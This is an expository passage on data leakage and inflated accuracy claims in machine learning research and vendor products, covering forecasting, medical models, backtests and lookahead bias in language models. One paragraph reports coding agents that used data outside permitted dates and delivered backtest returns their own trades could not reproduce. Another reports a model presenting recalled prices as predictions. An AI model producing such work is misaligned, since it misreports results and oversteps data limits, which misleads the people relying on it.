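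The 55% is a poor guide to how common leakage is. People tend to review a field when its results look suspicious, which inflates the share, but most reviewers read only the papers and not the code, so they miss some leakage.

Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues (2026) avoided the first problem in *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* by drawing a random sample of 101 papers, published between 2019 and 2023, on predicting which parts of a program contain bugs. In 24 papers they found no test on unseen data, and in seven more they couldn't tell whether there had been one. So about three papers in ten gave no usable evidence of how the model would do on new software. Only 19 linked to their code. Of the 67 that linked to their data or identified it precisely, 24 had at least one broken link.

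Destefanis and colleagues counted 427 issues, and only one paper had none. The total overstates the problem because 50 of the issues are just paywalled papers, which has no bearing on accuracy. The researchers did not recompute any scores, so the audit can't show how many results were wrong.

### Civil war forecasts

To measure the effect on scores, Kapoor and Narayanan reran studies that try to predict civil war outbreaks. Several political scientists had reported that complex models, such as random forests, did this far better than logistic regression, and some of the scores were almost perfect.

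Kapoor and Narayanan's search found 124 papers, of which 12 focused on prediction, tested their models on separate data and shared all their code and data. They found leakage in four of the 12, the only ones that claimed complex models beat logistic regression. In one, the researchers had filled gaps in the training and test data together. In two others, they had wrongly reused a dataset in which the gaps were already filled, and in the fourth, they had used inputs that stood in for the outcome.

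After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the four papers. In the fourth, their lead in AUROC fell from 0.14 to 0.01. All four had appeared in leading journals, and Kapoor and Narayanan say nobody could have caught the errors by reading the papers.

Sharma planted leaks on purpose and found that the one from filling in missing values was harmless. But Sharma filled them in with medians, which carry almost no information about any single case. Methods that use a case's other columns, and sometimes its outcome, can carry much more. If a vendor says it "imputed missing values" before splitting the data, an auditor should therefore ask which method it used.

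Some of the claimed advantages may also have been luck. Nine of the 12 papers gave no measure of uncertainty when they compared models. One paper tested its model on data containing only 11 outbreaks of war. The model's AUROC was 0.85, with a 95% interval from 0.66 to 0.95, and its lead over simpler models could easily have arisen by chance.

### Synthetic patients and customers

Reported performance fell most on reanalysis in research on preterm birth. In 2008 a research group published recordings of the electrical activity of the uterus in 300 pregnancies, 38 of which ended early. Many studies then reported predicting early births from these recordings almost without error. In *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020) found 24 machine learning studies on the recordings and judged that only three had tested their models soundly.

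Eleven of the others appeared to have oversampled before splitting the data. They had used SMOTE or a similar method, which takes a real case of the rarer outcome, finds another like it and creates a synthetic case somewhere between the two. Balancing 38 early births against 262 other births requires about six synthetic cases for every real early birth. As with simple duplication, splitting the data afterwards puts near-copies in both the training and test sets, and many of the test cases are synthetic.

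Vandewiele and colleagues used random data to show how much applying SMOTE before splitting the data can inflate results. They generated 10,000 cases with five random variables each and labelled a random 10% as positive, so there was nothing to learn. A model trained after the split had an AUROC of 0.48, compared with 0.95 when SMOTE was applied before the split.

They then rebuilt all 11 studies, programming more than fifty measurements described in the papers. Where a paper left out a detail, they made the choice most favourable to it. They ran each method once with oversampling before the split and once with oversampling after it. These are the AUROCs for the six studies that had reported one for all the recordings:

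| Model in the study | Claimed | Rerun, oversampling before the split | Rerun, oversampling after the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| AdaBoost | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| Random forest | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| Support vector machine | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Neural network | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.51 |
| Quadratic discriminant analysis | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.62 |

The other five studies had reported accuracy, or an AUROC for early recordings only. Their corrected AUROCs were between 0.47 and 0.57. Even after Vandewiele and colleagues tried 19 oversampling methods and tuned each one, the best result for any study was 0.65.

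This reconstruction can't prove what the original researchers did, but it is strong evidence, because only the leaky version came close to the published scores. The leak raised scores by 0.36 to 0.49, much more than the 0.177 that Roth got from oversampling too early on 200 rows. The recordings contain little usable signal and very few early births, and leaks inflate scores most in such data.

One of the paper's reviewers remarked that the errors were quite obvious. They had nevertheless got past the reviewers of several well-regarded journals.

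The same mistake appears in research on predicting customer loss, though it explains less there. IBM's sample Telco dataset covers 7,043 customers of a fictional telephone company, 26.5% of whom left, so predicting that everyone stays is 73.5% accurate. Several papers report accuracies of 95 to 99% on this dataset, and the most cited reports 99.01%.

Roy (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy*, ran ten types of model on Telco with 15 random splits each. Roy balanced the data in two ways. One was SMOTE. The other was class weighting, which makes errors on the rarer outcome count for more during training and creates no new cases. The average accuracies were:

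| Order of steps | SMOTE | Class weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Split first | 76.8% | 76.6% |
| Balance first | 84.0% | 76.7% |

The order of steps mattered only with SMOTE, because only SMOTE creates cases that can mix training and test data. Roy estimates that about 36% of the synthetic training cases lay between a test case and one of its neighbours.

Roy puts more weight on F1, which rose from 0.58 to 0.84 with SMOTE, but that rise combines the effect of the leak with the effect of a changed test set. Balancing the data before splitting it means that half the customers in the test set are leavers. The properly tested models had an average sensitivity of about 60% and, calculated from the other reported figures, a specificity of about 83%. At those rates, moving to a balanced test set would raise F1 from about 0.57 to 0.68 even without a leak, while accuracy would fall from 77% to 71%. The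 rise in F1 therefore overstates the effect of the leak, and the rise in accuracy understates it.

The 99.01% score remains unexplained. Roy did not rerun that study and does not attribute its score to leakage, and the leaky pipeline scored 15 points lower. The study used a variant called SMOTE-ENN, which also deletes cases whose nearest neighbours mostly have the other outcome. Doing that before the split would remove many of the hardest-to-predict customers from the test data, much as leaving out borderline patients makes an autism test easier. That could account for much of the gap, but someone would have to run the pipeline with SMOTE-ENN to find out.

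Roy also calculates that a properly evaluated model should not exceed 99.74%, because 18 combinations of customer details appear in the data with both outcomes. That limit is of little use here because almost every customer's record is unique, so the calculation misses nearly all the unpredictability in whether people leave. The 77% that ten quite different models reached is a much better benchmark for a vendor's claim on this kind of data.

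### Inputs that contain the answer

A single bad column can produce a perfect score, and it is easier to overlook than oversampling too early, which leaves synthetic cases in the data. *When Administrative Networks Fail* (Paz, 2025) describes a model to predict which civil engineering students at an Argentine university would drop out, using records from their first three semesters. The data covered 1,343 students, and Paz tested each entry year on a model trained on the other years. The first version scored 1.00 on both F1 and AUROC.

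The developer, Paz, caught the fault himself when he looked for inputs with an unusually strong link to the outcome and found two. One recorded whether a student was still enrolled after the three semesters. No student marked as enrolled had dropped out, compared with 89.3% of the rest. The other recorded whether the student had graduated, which rules out dropping out by definition. Without the two fields, F1 fell to 0.941 and AUROC to 0.978.

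Those scores are still very high, and the corrected model relies most on a field called "LastActivityDate", which has about three times the weight of the next input. The field is legitimate if it follows Paz's rule that every input had to stop at the end of the third semester. But if the university overwrites the date each time a student does something, the field shows fairly directly who stopped coming, so an auditor would need to see how the university fills it in. Because 0.978 can look modest next to 1.00, it is easy to stop searching after finding the first leak.

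Research on chronic kidney disease has a similar problem on a larger scale. Doctors diagnose the disease mainly from creatinine in the blood, a filtration rate estimated from it, and albumin in the urine. Many models take those measurements as inputs, so they can score well by relearning the diagnostic rule. In *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction*, Hossain, Kibria and Shahriar (2026) scored 19 studies for this kind of leakage. The 14 with high leakage scores averaged 95.5% accuracy, and the five with low scores averaged 80.2%.

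Hossain and colleagues attribute the 15-point gap to leakage, but their own experiment suggests that most of it has another cause. They trained four models with and without the diagnostic measurements. Adding the measurements raised accuracy from 92.5–97.5% to 98.75–100%, a gain of 1.25 to 7.5 points. These accuracies are all multiples of 1.25%, as they would be in a test of 80 patients, so the smallest gain may be just one more patient classified correctly.

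The rest of the gap more likely comes from differences in the data the two groups of studies used. Eight of the 14 high-leakage studies used the same public set of 400 patients, and none of the low-leakage studies did.

The leakage scores have problems too. One of the five studies scored as low-leakage used a diagnostic urine test as an input. Hossain and colleagues also mark down studies that used current creatinine to predict disease diagnosed later, although a doctor would have that result at the time of the prediction. Whether an input is a leak depends on the product's claimed purpose. Creatinine is a reasonable input for forecasting kidney disease two years ahead, but it would make the accuracy figure meaningless for a product that is supposed to detect existing disease without a blood test.

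### Checking figures without the data

Every recomputed score in these cases came from public data or a researcher's own records. Vendors rarely release their data or records. Kapoor and Narayanan left commercial products out of their survey, so this literature doesn't show how often advertised figures would fail reanalysis. However, one kind of check needs only the published figures and a description of the test.

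Suppose a vendor tests a product on 50 patients with a disease and reports a sensitivity of 93%. Each patient accounts for two percentage points, so the sensitivity could be 92% or 94%, but not 93%. Either the reported sensitivity or the number of patients is wrong.

Psychologists have used checks like this for years. GRIM, a test described in *Beyond fabrication* (2026), flags averages that are impossible for the stated number of people. A program called statcheck recalculated about 250,000 p-values, which measure statistical significance, and found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers it covered.

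Fazekas and Kovács (2023), in *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*, extended the idea to 20 measures of prediction performance. The basic test has four steps:

1. Take the number of positive and negative cases in the test set.
2. List every possible combination of correctly flagged positives and correctly cleared negatives. With 38 positives and 262 negatives, there are 39 × 263 = 10,257.
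3. Work out the reported measures for each combination, allowing for rounding.
4. If no combination produces all the reported figures, then the figures or the description of the test must be wrong.

The check doesn't rely on probability, so when run correctly, it never flags figures that came from the experiment described. A faster version tries each possible value of one of the two counts and solves for the other, which makes it practical for test sets with millions of cases. Cross-validated results are harder to check because each part of the data has its own table of results and papers usually report only the averages. For these, Fazekas and Kovács use integer programming, which covers accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and the average of the last two.

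Part of the check is simple enough to do by hand. Accuracy is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity:

accuracy = base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × specificity

It must therefore lie between the two. Rearranging the formula gives the base rate of the test:

base rate = (specificity − accuracy) ÷ (specificity − sensitivity)

One of the preterm-birth papers reported an accuracy of 94.47%, a sensitivity of 91.39% and a specificity of 97.33%. The formula gives a base rate of about 48%, but only 38 of the 300 pregnancies, or 13%, ended early. The paper mentions oversampling the early births to 244 but doesn't make clear whether the test included the synthetic ones. With 244 early births and 262 others, the base rate would be 48%.

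The hand calculation is only approximate because those figures are averages over five parts of the data. Fazekas and Kovács did the full calculation. They tried all 918 ways of dividing the original 300 cases into five parts, and none could have produced the reported figures. When they repeated the test with 244 early births, they found a division that could. This agrees with what Vandewiele and colleagues had concluded by rebuilding the study, and it took far less work. Kovács co-wrote both papers, so the two results are not fully independent, but anyone can repeat the arithmetic.

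The checks have also found figures that are inflated without any leak. For nearly two decades, researchers have compared programs that trace blood vessels in photographs of the retina, mostly on the same 20 test images. The retina fills a disc in the middle of each image, and any program can tell that the pixels outside the disc, about 30% of the total, contain no vessels. Counting them raises an accuracy of 94% to 95.8%. Fazekas and Kovács tested whether the figures in 100 papers were consistent with including or excluding these pixels. About 30% fitted neither method, and each of the rest fitted only one, so most published rankings compare figures that measure different things.

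They also tried to test the ten most-cited papers from a survey of programs that classify skin lesions, and seven gave enough detail. Two of these passed, and three had a few inconsistent figures that might be typing errors. The last two had figures that did not fit the tests they described. One gave an accuracy higher than both its sensitivity and its specificity, which is impossible. The other averaged its figures in an unusual way that made sensitivity equal to accuracy. Other researchers still cite both papers when ranking their own methods. An earlier audit by the team behind the software-defect study used similar checks and found demonstrable errors in 22 of 49 papers.

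Passing the test is weak evidence that a figure is sound. Paz's first model scored 100% because two inputs contained the answer, yet that score would pass, since 100% is possible with a test set of any size. The test also can't check an AUROC, which doesn't come from a single table of results. Rounding makes the test weaker when there are many positive cases. A sensitivity of 93% is impossible with 50 positive cases, but with 5,000, about 50 different counts round to 93%.

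The base-rate formula may be the most useful part for a buyer, since vendors often print the three figures it requires. If a brochure gives 95% accuracy, 97% sensitivity and 93% specificity, roughly half of the test cases were positive. About 93% of the product's alerts would be right on that test, but only about 51% would be right in a hospital with a base rate of 7%.

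## Backtests compared with live results

In a backtest, a developer runs a prediction method on past dates to estimate how well it would have done. An auditor mainly needs to establish whether each prediction used only information that existed at the time. Arithmetic checks can reveal impossible figures, but they can't establish this. Most of the evidence comes from finance, because sellers of trading strategies rely heavily on backtests. The same problems arise when developers test forecasts of customer loss, crime or illness on old records.

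### How later information gets into a backtest

The historical data used in a backtest may have changed since it was first recorded. Statistical agencies publish a first estimate of employment or economic growth and then revise it, sometimes for years. A backtest that downloads today's figure for March 2020 uses a number that nobody had at the time. Careful researchers use each figure as the agency first published it, as Jia (2026) did in *HindsightBench*, a test of language models on monthly US economic data. Paz's dropout model may have had a similar problem, because it relied on a "last activity" date that the university could have overwritten.

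A backtest on today's 100 largest companies leaves out companies that were once that large but have since shrunk or gone bankrupt, so the strategy never loses money on them. Finance researchers call this survivorship bias. Timing errors are harder to see. A signal calculated from Friday's closing price can't guide a trade made on the Monday before, but a spreadsheet backtest can include that trade if its columns are misaligned by one row.

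Developers also test many strategies and keep the best. They usually compare them by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the volatility of the returns. A yearly ratio of 1 is generally considered good. The ratio of a strategy with no skill, measured over five years, varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.45, so the best of 100 independent strategies with no skill will have a ratio of about 1.1. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014) proves that trying a fairly small number of variants is enough to produce high simulated performance. Investors can rarely correct for this, because analysts seldom report how many variants they tried.

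Language models add a newer risk because they may have been trained on articles about the events they are supposed to predict. Restricting the inputs to old news does not remove what the model learned in training.

Many developers don't report even the older precautions. In *Agentic Trading*, Xia, You and colleagues (2026) reviewed 80 trading systems built on language models and tested in markets or simulations. Only 50 reported splitting their data consistently by time, 48 reported a control for survivorship bias, and 47 reported trading costs. Some of the others may have taken these precautions without mentioning them.

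AI agents can also produce unreliable backtests. *FinCosmos* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents in 120 sessions, in which they had to find their own data on the web and backtest a strategy for a simulated investor. The agent delivered the strategy the investor wanted in 25 sessions. In 15 of those it also kept its data within the permitted dates, and in 14 it also avoided using later information in the backtest. None of those 14 sessions produced a list of trades that reproduced the reported returns. The simulated investor, played by another language model, approved 23% of all sessions in the study, so a customer's approval is poor evidence that a backtest is correct.

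### F-Squared's early signals

A one-week timing error produced a false track record for AlphaSector, a strategy sold by the Massachusetts firm F-Squared. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment advisers, set out the facts in *In the Matter of F-Squared Investments, Inc* (2014). AlphaSector traded nine exchange-traded funds, each holding shares from one industry. From September 2008, F-Squared advertised results going back to April 2001.

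For most of that period, the strategy held a fund if its average price over the past 41 or 61 weeks had risen since the week before. Nobody can calculate that signal until the week is over. F-Squared applied each signal one week early, so its simulated portfolio bought funds just before the price rises that triggered "buy" signals and sold them just before the falls that triggered "sell" signals.

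| $100,000 invested on 1 April 2001 | Value on 24 August 2008 | Gain | Return per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500, an index of large US companies | $128,000 | $28,000 | 3.4% |
| AlphaSector with correctly timed signals | $138,000 | $38,000 | 4.5% |
| AlphaSector with signals one week early | $235,000 | $135,000 | 12.2% |

In a press release on the case, the SEC (2014) said that the error inflated the results by "approximately 350 percent". That figure compares the gains. The advertised gain of $135,000 was about 355% of the correct gain of $38,000, or 255% larger, but the final value was only 70% larger. A buyer may care most about the comparison with the market. About $97,000 of F-Squared's advertised $107,000 lead over the S&P 500 came from the error.

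A buyer who only asked whether a return of 12% a year over seven years was plausible would probably have accepted the figure. Rerunning the calculation was a much better check. The employee who built the record realised the mistake by late September 2008, within weeks of the first advertisements, and alerted Howard Present, F-Squared's co-founder and chief executive. F-Squared kept using the figures until September 2013. That July, executives at the company that supplied the signals had told Present that they could not reproduce the advertised results.

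Even with correct timing, the record would have been misleading. F-Squared advertised the results as "not backtested" and said that an adviser had used the signals to manage clients' money since 2001. The adviser had never used such a strategy, and the person who wrote the algorithm was 14 years old in 2001. Present repeatedly asked for the client records but never received any. By June 2014, about $28.5 billion was invested using AlphaSector strategies. F-Squared admitted wrongdoing and paid $35 million to settle a case under the law on performance advertising.

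### How well backtests have predicted later results

F-Squared's error was unusual, but ordinary backtests are also a weak guide to later performance. *All that glitters is not gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) examined 888 strategies written on Quantopian, a website for building trading algorithms. Each strategy had at least six months of market data from after its author finished it. The backtest's Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance, a correlation of at most 0.16. The more backtests an author had run on a strategy, the further its later results fell short of the backtest, as one would expect if repeated testing had inflated the backtest results.

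Luck accounts for part of the weak relationship. An annualized Sharpe ratio measured over six months has a standard error of about 1.4, so even a sound backtest would predict it poorly. But luck can't explain all of it, because some features of the backtests did predict later results. Volatility and the largest loss from a peak were better predictors than returns, and a machine learning model that combined many features explained 17% of the variation among strategies it wasn't trained on. A buyer can therefore learn something about a strategy's risk from a backtest, but very little about its future returns.

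Investment banks' products fell short by a similar margin. Alpha Architect (2018), an asset manager's research site, describes a study of 215 strategies that global investment banks had developed and promoted. The median drop in the Sharpe ratio between the backtest and the live period was 73%, which would turn a ratio of 1.5 into about 0.4. The drop reflects more than leakage, because banks tend to launch the strategies that have recently done best, markets change, and competitors copy whatever works. The study covered strategies in general, and there is no comparable figure for AI trading products because their sellers publish few live records that outsiders can check.

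### Language models that have read the outcome

On 28 July 2020 Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and the next day its shares rose by as much as 318%. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) gave Meta's Llama-3.3-70B only the company's name, its ticker symbol and the date of the rise, and asked whether the shares had gone up or down. The model assigned "up" a probability of 0.9999. If a developer shows this model the original headline and it predicts a rise, nobody can tell whether the headline influenced the prediction.

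Gao and colleagues turned this question into a test that works for any company and date. The model may answer "up", "down" or "unknown", and they define its lookahead propensity (LAP) as

LAP = P(up) + P(down).

They then check whether the model's forecasts work better where LAP is high, by fitting

outcome = *a* + *b* × forecast + *c* × LAP + *d* × (forecast × LAP).

A positive *d* suggests that memory is helping the forecasts. When the model predicted next-day share returns from headlines, a one-step improvement in its forecast was associated with a return 0.21 percentage points higher. Raising LAP by one standard deviation added another 0.067 points, or about a third. For forecasts of companies' capital spending, the same increase in LAP added about 12%. In the period after the model's training data ended, neither effect was statistically significant.

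The result could also arise because a model may remember most about days with dramatic news, and dramatic headlines may be easier to interpret. The effect disappears after the cutoff, but this is only weak evidence against that explanation because LAP falls almost to zero there and varies little. When Jia ran a similar regression on other models, *d* was significantly positive for one and significantly negative for another, so the test may not mean the same thing for every model.

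Asking models for facts provides more direct evidence. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) built multiple-choice questions about 2,226 dated US facts, such as month-end share prices, inflation figures and interest rate decisions. To measure knowledge, they excluded numerical questions that a guesser could answer by repeating the previous month's value, and weighted the interest rate decisions so that always answering "unchanged" earned no advantage. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 76%, compared with about 27% expected from guessing.

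In a second version of the questions, each answer came with either "I know this value" or "I do not know". GPT-5 picked "I know this value" only 38% of the time, and it gave the correct value for 61% of the facts for which it picked "I do not know". A developer who filters out only the facts the model marks as known would therefore leave much of the leakage in place.

Qian and colleagues also tested the most common safeguard, telling the model to answer as of a past date. GPT-5's claims of prior knowledge dropped from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%. When they told it the date was 31 December 2020 and asked for Intel's share price at the end of January, it labelled its answer a prediction and chose $55.51, the exact price. A backtest would count this as a correct forecast.

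*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) estimated the effect on profits by running five trading agents, all using GPT-4o, on two half-year periods, one in 2021, before the model's October 2023 cutoff, and one in late 2024. The market rose about 13% in each period. The agents' returns were 50 to 72% lower in the later period, and their Sharpe ratios were 51 to 62% lower. In a separate test, GPT-4o and two other models averaged 85 to 93% on questions about past prices and market events.

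Those recall scores are hard to reconcile with Qian and colleagues' results, in which GPT-4o got 33% of month-end share prices right on four-option questions. The two studies asked different questions, and Qian's also covered dates after GPT-4o's cutoff, but the gap is large. The fall in profits is uncertain too, because all five agents used the same model on the same stocks, and half a year is too short to measure a Sharpe ratio well. Even a precisely measured fall would not be enough to show leakage, since a model can do worse after its cutoff for other reasons.

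### Why comparing scores before and after the cutoff fails

A model's information becomes more out of date the further past its training cutoff an event falls. Someone who stopped reading the news in December would forecast January's events better than next October's, without having cheated on either. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, call this recency. Recency and leakage can both raise scores on older questions, so a drop after the cutoff doesn't show which of them caused it.

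They demonstrated this with five leading models that could not have cheated. The questions came from ForecastBench, a public project that collects forecasts of future events and scores them once the outcomes are known. For each model, Zhang and Stadie kept only questions that resolved at least 30 days after its documented cutoff, so its training data could not contain the answers. They scored each forecast by how far it improved on the forecast of a crowd of human participants:

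score = (crowd forecast − outcome)² − (model forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If the crowd's forecast was 60%, the model's was 80% and the event happened, the score is the crowd's squared error minus the model's, or 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12. Zhang and Stadie then split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half and ran the standard check for leakage. It flagged four of the five models (GPT-5, Gemini-3.1-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GPT-5.5), with gaps of 0.044 to 0.061 in favour of the earlier questions.

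The fifth, MiniMax-M3, had the latest cutoff and therefore the shortest test period, March to July 2026. With all five models restricted to those months, none of the gaps was significant and GPT-5.5's fell from 0.061 to 0.008, so the check's earlier results had mostly reflected the length of each model's test period.

More questions would not help. Zhang and Stadie write the average error on questions of a given age as

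measured error = honest error − leakage,

where the honest error is what the model would have scored without any leaked information. After the cutoff there is no leakage, so the measured error is the honest error. Before the cutoff, an auditor sees only the difference between two unknowns. Squared errors run from 0 to 1, so if a model's average error on old questions is 0.15, its honest error could be anything from 0.15 to 1, and leakage could account for anything from nothing to 0.85. A model that scores equally well before and after its cutoff is not necessarily clean either, because leakage could be hiding a weakness on older questions.

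The agents in *Profit Mirage* may have traded worse in late 2024 partly because GPT-4o's cutoff was about a year earlier and its knowledge of companies was out of date. The recall tests show that leakage was possible, but not how much of the lost return it explains.

### How a partial memory inflates a score

Zhang and Stadie also worked out how much a leak is worth. They assume that leaked information pulls the model's forecast part of the way from its honest value *h* towards the outcome *Y*:

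forecast = (1 − *w*) × *h* + *w* × *Y*

Here *w* is the share of the distance that the leak covers. The remaining error is (1 − *w*) times the honest error, and squaring it gives (1 − *w*)² times the honest squared error. The leak therefore improves the score by

(*h* − *Y*)² × *w*(2 − *w*).

Suppose a model with no memory of the outcome would forecast 40%, and the event happens. Its squared error is 0.6² = 0.36. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 70%, the error falls to 0.3² = 0.09. That reduction of 0.27 is 75% of what a perfect memory would achieve. Even moving 30% of the way (*w* = 0.3) achieves 51%. A general impression that a company did well that year will therefore produce much of the same improvement in a backtest, even if the model hasn't memorised the answer.

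Because of the first factor in the formula, leakage adds most on questions whose outcomes surprised people, which are also the questions where a product would look most impressive. If a forecast made without leaked information was already 95% and the event happened, leakage could add almost nothing. An average leakage rate across all questions hides this difference.

Zhang and Stadie tested the formula by training two copies of an open model, Qwen3.5-35B, on 95 million tokens (word fragments) each, including news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions. One copy's documents leaked the outcomes, while the other's omitted them. Questions with no planted documents showed no inflation. One document per question reduced the squared error by about 0.01, 16 by about 0.04 and 64 by 0.063. The formula's predictions fell within the margin of error in seven of ten groups of questions. It overstated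 the gain most on the hardest questions, because the model absorbed less of the leak there.

### Two ways to measure the leak

An auditor needs information from outside the backtest to distinguish leakage from recency. Zhang and Stadie describe two methods that can supply this information.

One way to detect leakage is to look for a sudden jump in error at the model's training cutoff. The benefit of recent training data should fade gradually, but leakage stops at the cutoff because the model can't have read about later outcomes. This method, called regression discontinuity, assumes that the error without leakage would change smoothly through the cutoff and that the auditor knows the date. It measures leakage only around that date, so estimating the total over several years requires a further assumption about what the error would have been in earlier periods without leakage. It can also miss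 leakage because articles about an event keep appearing for months, and the model will have seen few of them for events just before its cutoff.

The other method, difference-in-differences, gives the same questions to the product's model and a control model that has no leakage. The auditor calculates how much each model's error rises from the earlier questions to the later ones, then subtracts the control's rise from the product's, which cancels out any difference in general ability. The method assumes that without leakage, both models' errors would have changed by the same amount. A control too weak to benefit from recent knowledge violates that assumption and makes leakage look larger. Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage in a Qwen model when they used a control better matched than the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo, but the estimate rose to 0.055 when they used GPT-3.5-Turbo itself.

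The planted leaks made it possible to check the jump method. The method measured a jump of 0.052 at the right date in the copy with leaked outcomes and 0.012 in the clean copy, but the true average inflation was only 0.024. Most of the planted documents reported that an event had not happened, so the model answered "no" too readily, which made its later forecasts worse and enlarged the jump. An auditor should therefore treat a jump as a sign of contamination and not subtract it directly from the advertised score.

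None of four leading commercial models showed a significant jump at its own cutoff when compared with newer models. In a separate test of five commercial models, including one of those four, Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage in any of them after adjusting for a matched control. These results don't rule out leakage, because the tests could reliably detect only effects of about 0.05 to 0.11 or more. They could have missed a gain as large as the one from sixteen planted documents per question. Halving the smallest effect they could reliably detect would take about four times as many questions.

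They did find one signal. GPT-5.5's advantage over forecasts that related OpenAI models had made before the outcomes dropped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124). Only 60 of the questions fell before the cutoff. Against models from other companies, the drop was 0.034 and not significant.

### When a model's knowledge really ends

The jump method depends on the cutoff date, as does the simpler precaution of testing only on later events. Vendors publish cutoff dates, but researchers who test models month by month often find different ones. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested models this way with 9,000 questions on financial facts from January 2023 to September 2026. It places the cutoff in the first month in which accuracy has fallen to its later, lower level.

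| Model | Vendor's date | Measured date | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | December 2023 | Mid-2021 | Qian and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | Third quarter of 2024 | Qian and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | June 2025 | Jia |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | October 2024 | Jia |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 | Li, Wan and colleagues |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | Li, Wan and colleagues |
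| GPT-5.6-Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 | Li, Wan and colleagues |
| GPT-6-Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 | Li, Wan and colleagues |

If a model's knowledge ends earlier than the vendor says, a developer who trusts the vendor's date only loses some usable test data. Jia found that knowledge ended three to eight months early in five of the seven models with official dates. Trusting the date is dangerous when the model's knowledge ends later than the vendor says. For example, a backtest of GPT-5.6-Sol that started on 17 February 2026 could include months of outcomes that the model partly knows.

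Measurements of knowledge cutoffs are rough. Jia's estimate of when Claude Haiku 4.5's knowledge ends differs by four months from that of Li, Wan and colleagues, who give a range of July 2024 to April 2025. Jia's method also measures how readily a model commits to an answer more than whether the answer is right. Qian and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B's claims of knowledge extended seven quarters past its actual knowledge. The June 2025 date for GPT-5.5 is also hard to reconcile with the jump Zhang and Stadie found at December 2025. The model's knowledge of widely reported events may extend later than its knowledge of monthly economic data, so an auditor should measure the cutoff on the kind of fact the product predicts. Jia's full set of tests cost $19 to $30 for a mid-priced model.

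A model can also know an outcome without using it in a forecast. Li, Wan and colleagues asked GPT-5.6-Sol to recall companies' quarterly earnings, and its hit rate was 87% for results published before its knowledge began to fade and 31% for those published afterwards. When they gave it the financial data available before each quarter and asked for a forecast, its error grew no more after its knowledge had faded than that of an older model, Qwen2.5-72B. In a different task, ranking US assets by expected return, all four models tested did worse relative to Qwen2.5-72B after their knowledge had faded. But Qwen2.5-72B is old enough that recency could explain some of the decline, and the later period was only three months long for three of the four models.

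### Ways to keep the outcome out

Since instructions don't work, developers often hide the names and dates. Jia's results suggest that this helps but doesn't remove what the model has learned. Jia gave models real US economic data and asked for market predictions, sometimes with a date moved by five and a half years. In all six of the 2026 models tested, the forecasts shifted to match the false date, becoming more pessimistic when it fell in a past crisis. Removing the date therefore takes away a strong cue, but other details can still reveal the period. For GPT-5.4-mini, those details accounted for 57% of the measured effect. Hiding a company's name also removes information that a forecaster could legitimately have known, so the test no longer matches the product.

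Products that search the web during a backtest need a filter to block pages from after the cutoff date. In *OracleProto* (2026), a system for rerunning old forecasting questions, 137 of 10,000 sampled search results that had passed a date filter still stated facts from after the cutoff. At that rate of 1.37%, if a model reads 20 results for each question and the leaks fall at random, about 24% of questions will have at least one leak.

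Another approach is to train a model only on text from before a chosen date. This prevents the leak if the text is dated correctly. Qian and colleagues tested eleven versions of three families of such models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable settings). All scored close to chance on facts from both before and after their cutoffs, so they had learned too little to stand in for a commercial model. Gao and colleagues cite a newer model of this kind with 4 billion parameters. Testing even a good one would show a buyer only how that model forecasts, and the vendor's product runs on a different model.

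The remaining option is to record forecasts before the outcome, which Zhang and Stadie recommend whenever a tester can wait. No model can have read about something that has not happened, and later revisions and missing companies cannot distort the test. ForecastBench works this way, and its archive of dated forecasts made the GPT-5.5 comparison possible. A vendor can do the same by sending each forecast to an independent party on the day it is made. The vendor must register the test in advance and report all of it, since a firm that starts twenty live records and later shows only the best one is still selecting its best result, as it could with backtests.

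### What live testing costs

The main cost is time. The following table gives the amount of live evidence needed for an 80% chance of showing, at the usual 5% significance level, that a product does better than chance:

| True performance | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| 55% of forecasts right, where guessing gets 50% | About 780 independent forecasts |
| 52% right, where guessing gets 50% | About 4,900 independent forecasts |
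| Yearly Sharpe ratio of 2 | About 2 years |
| Yearly Sharpe ratio of 1 | About 8 years |
| Yearly Sharpe ratio of 0.5 | About 31 years |

At one forecast per trading day, 780 forecasts take about three years and 4,900 take nearly twenty. Forecasting 100 shares every day doesn't generate evidence 100 times faster, because most shares rise and fall together. Products that make many separate short-term predictions, such as which machines will overheat in the next hour, can generate enough evidence within weeks.

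A claim of very high accuracy also takes fewer forecasts to test than a modest one. If a vendor says its product is right 90% of the time about whether a share will rise, 50 independent forecasts should produce about 45 correct answers. A product that was only guessing would get 35 or more right less than 1% of the time. A buyer could check the claim with ten weeks of daily forecasts.

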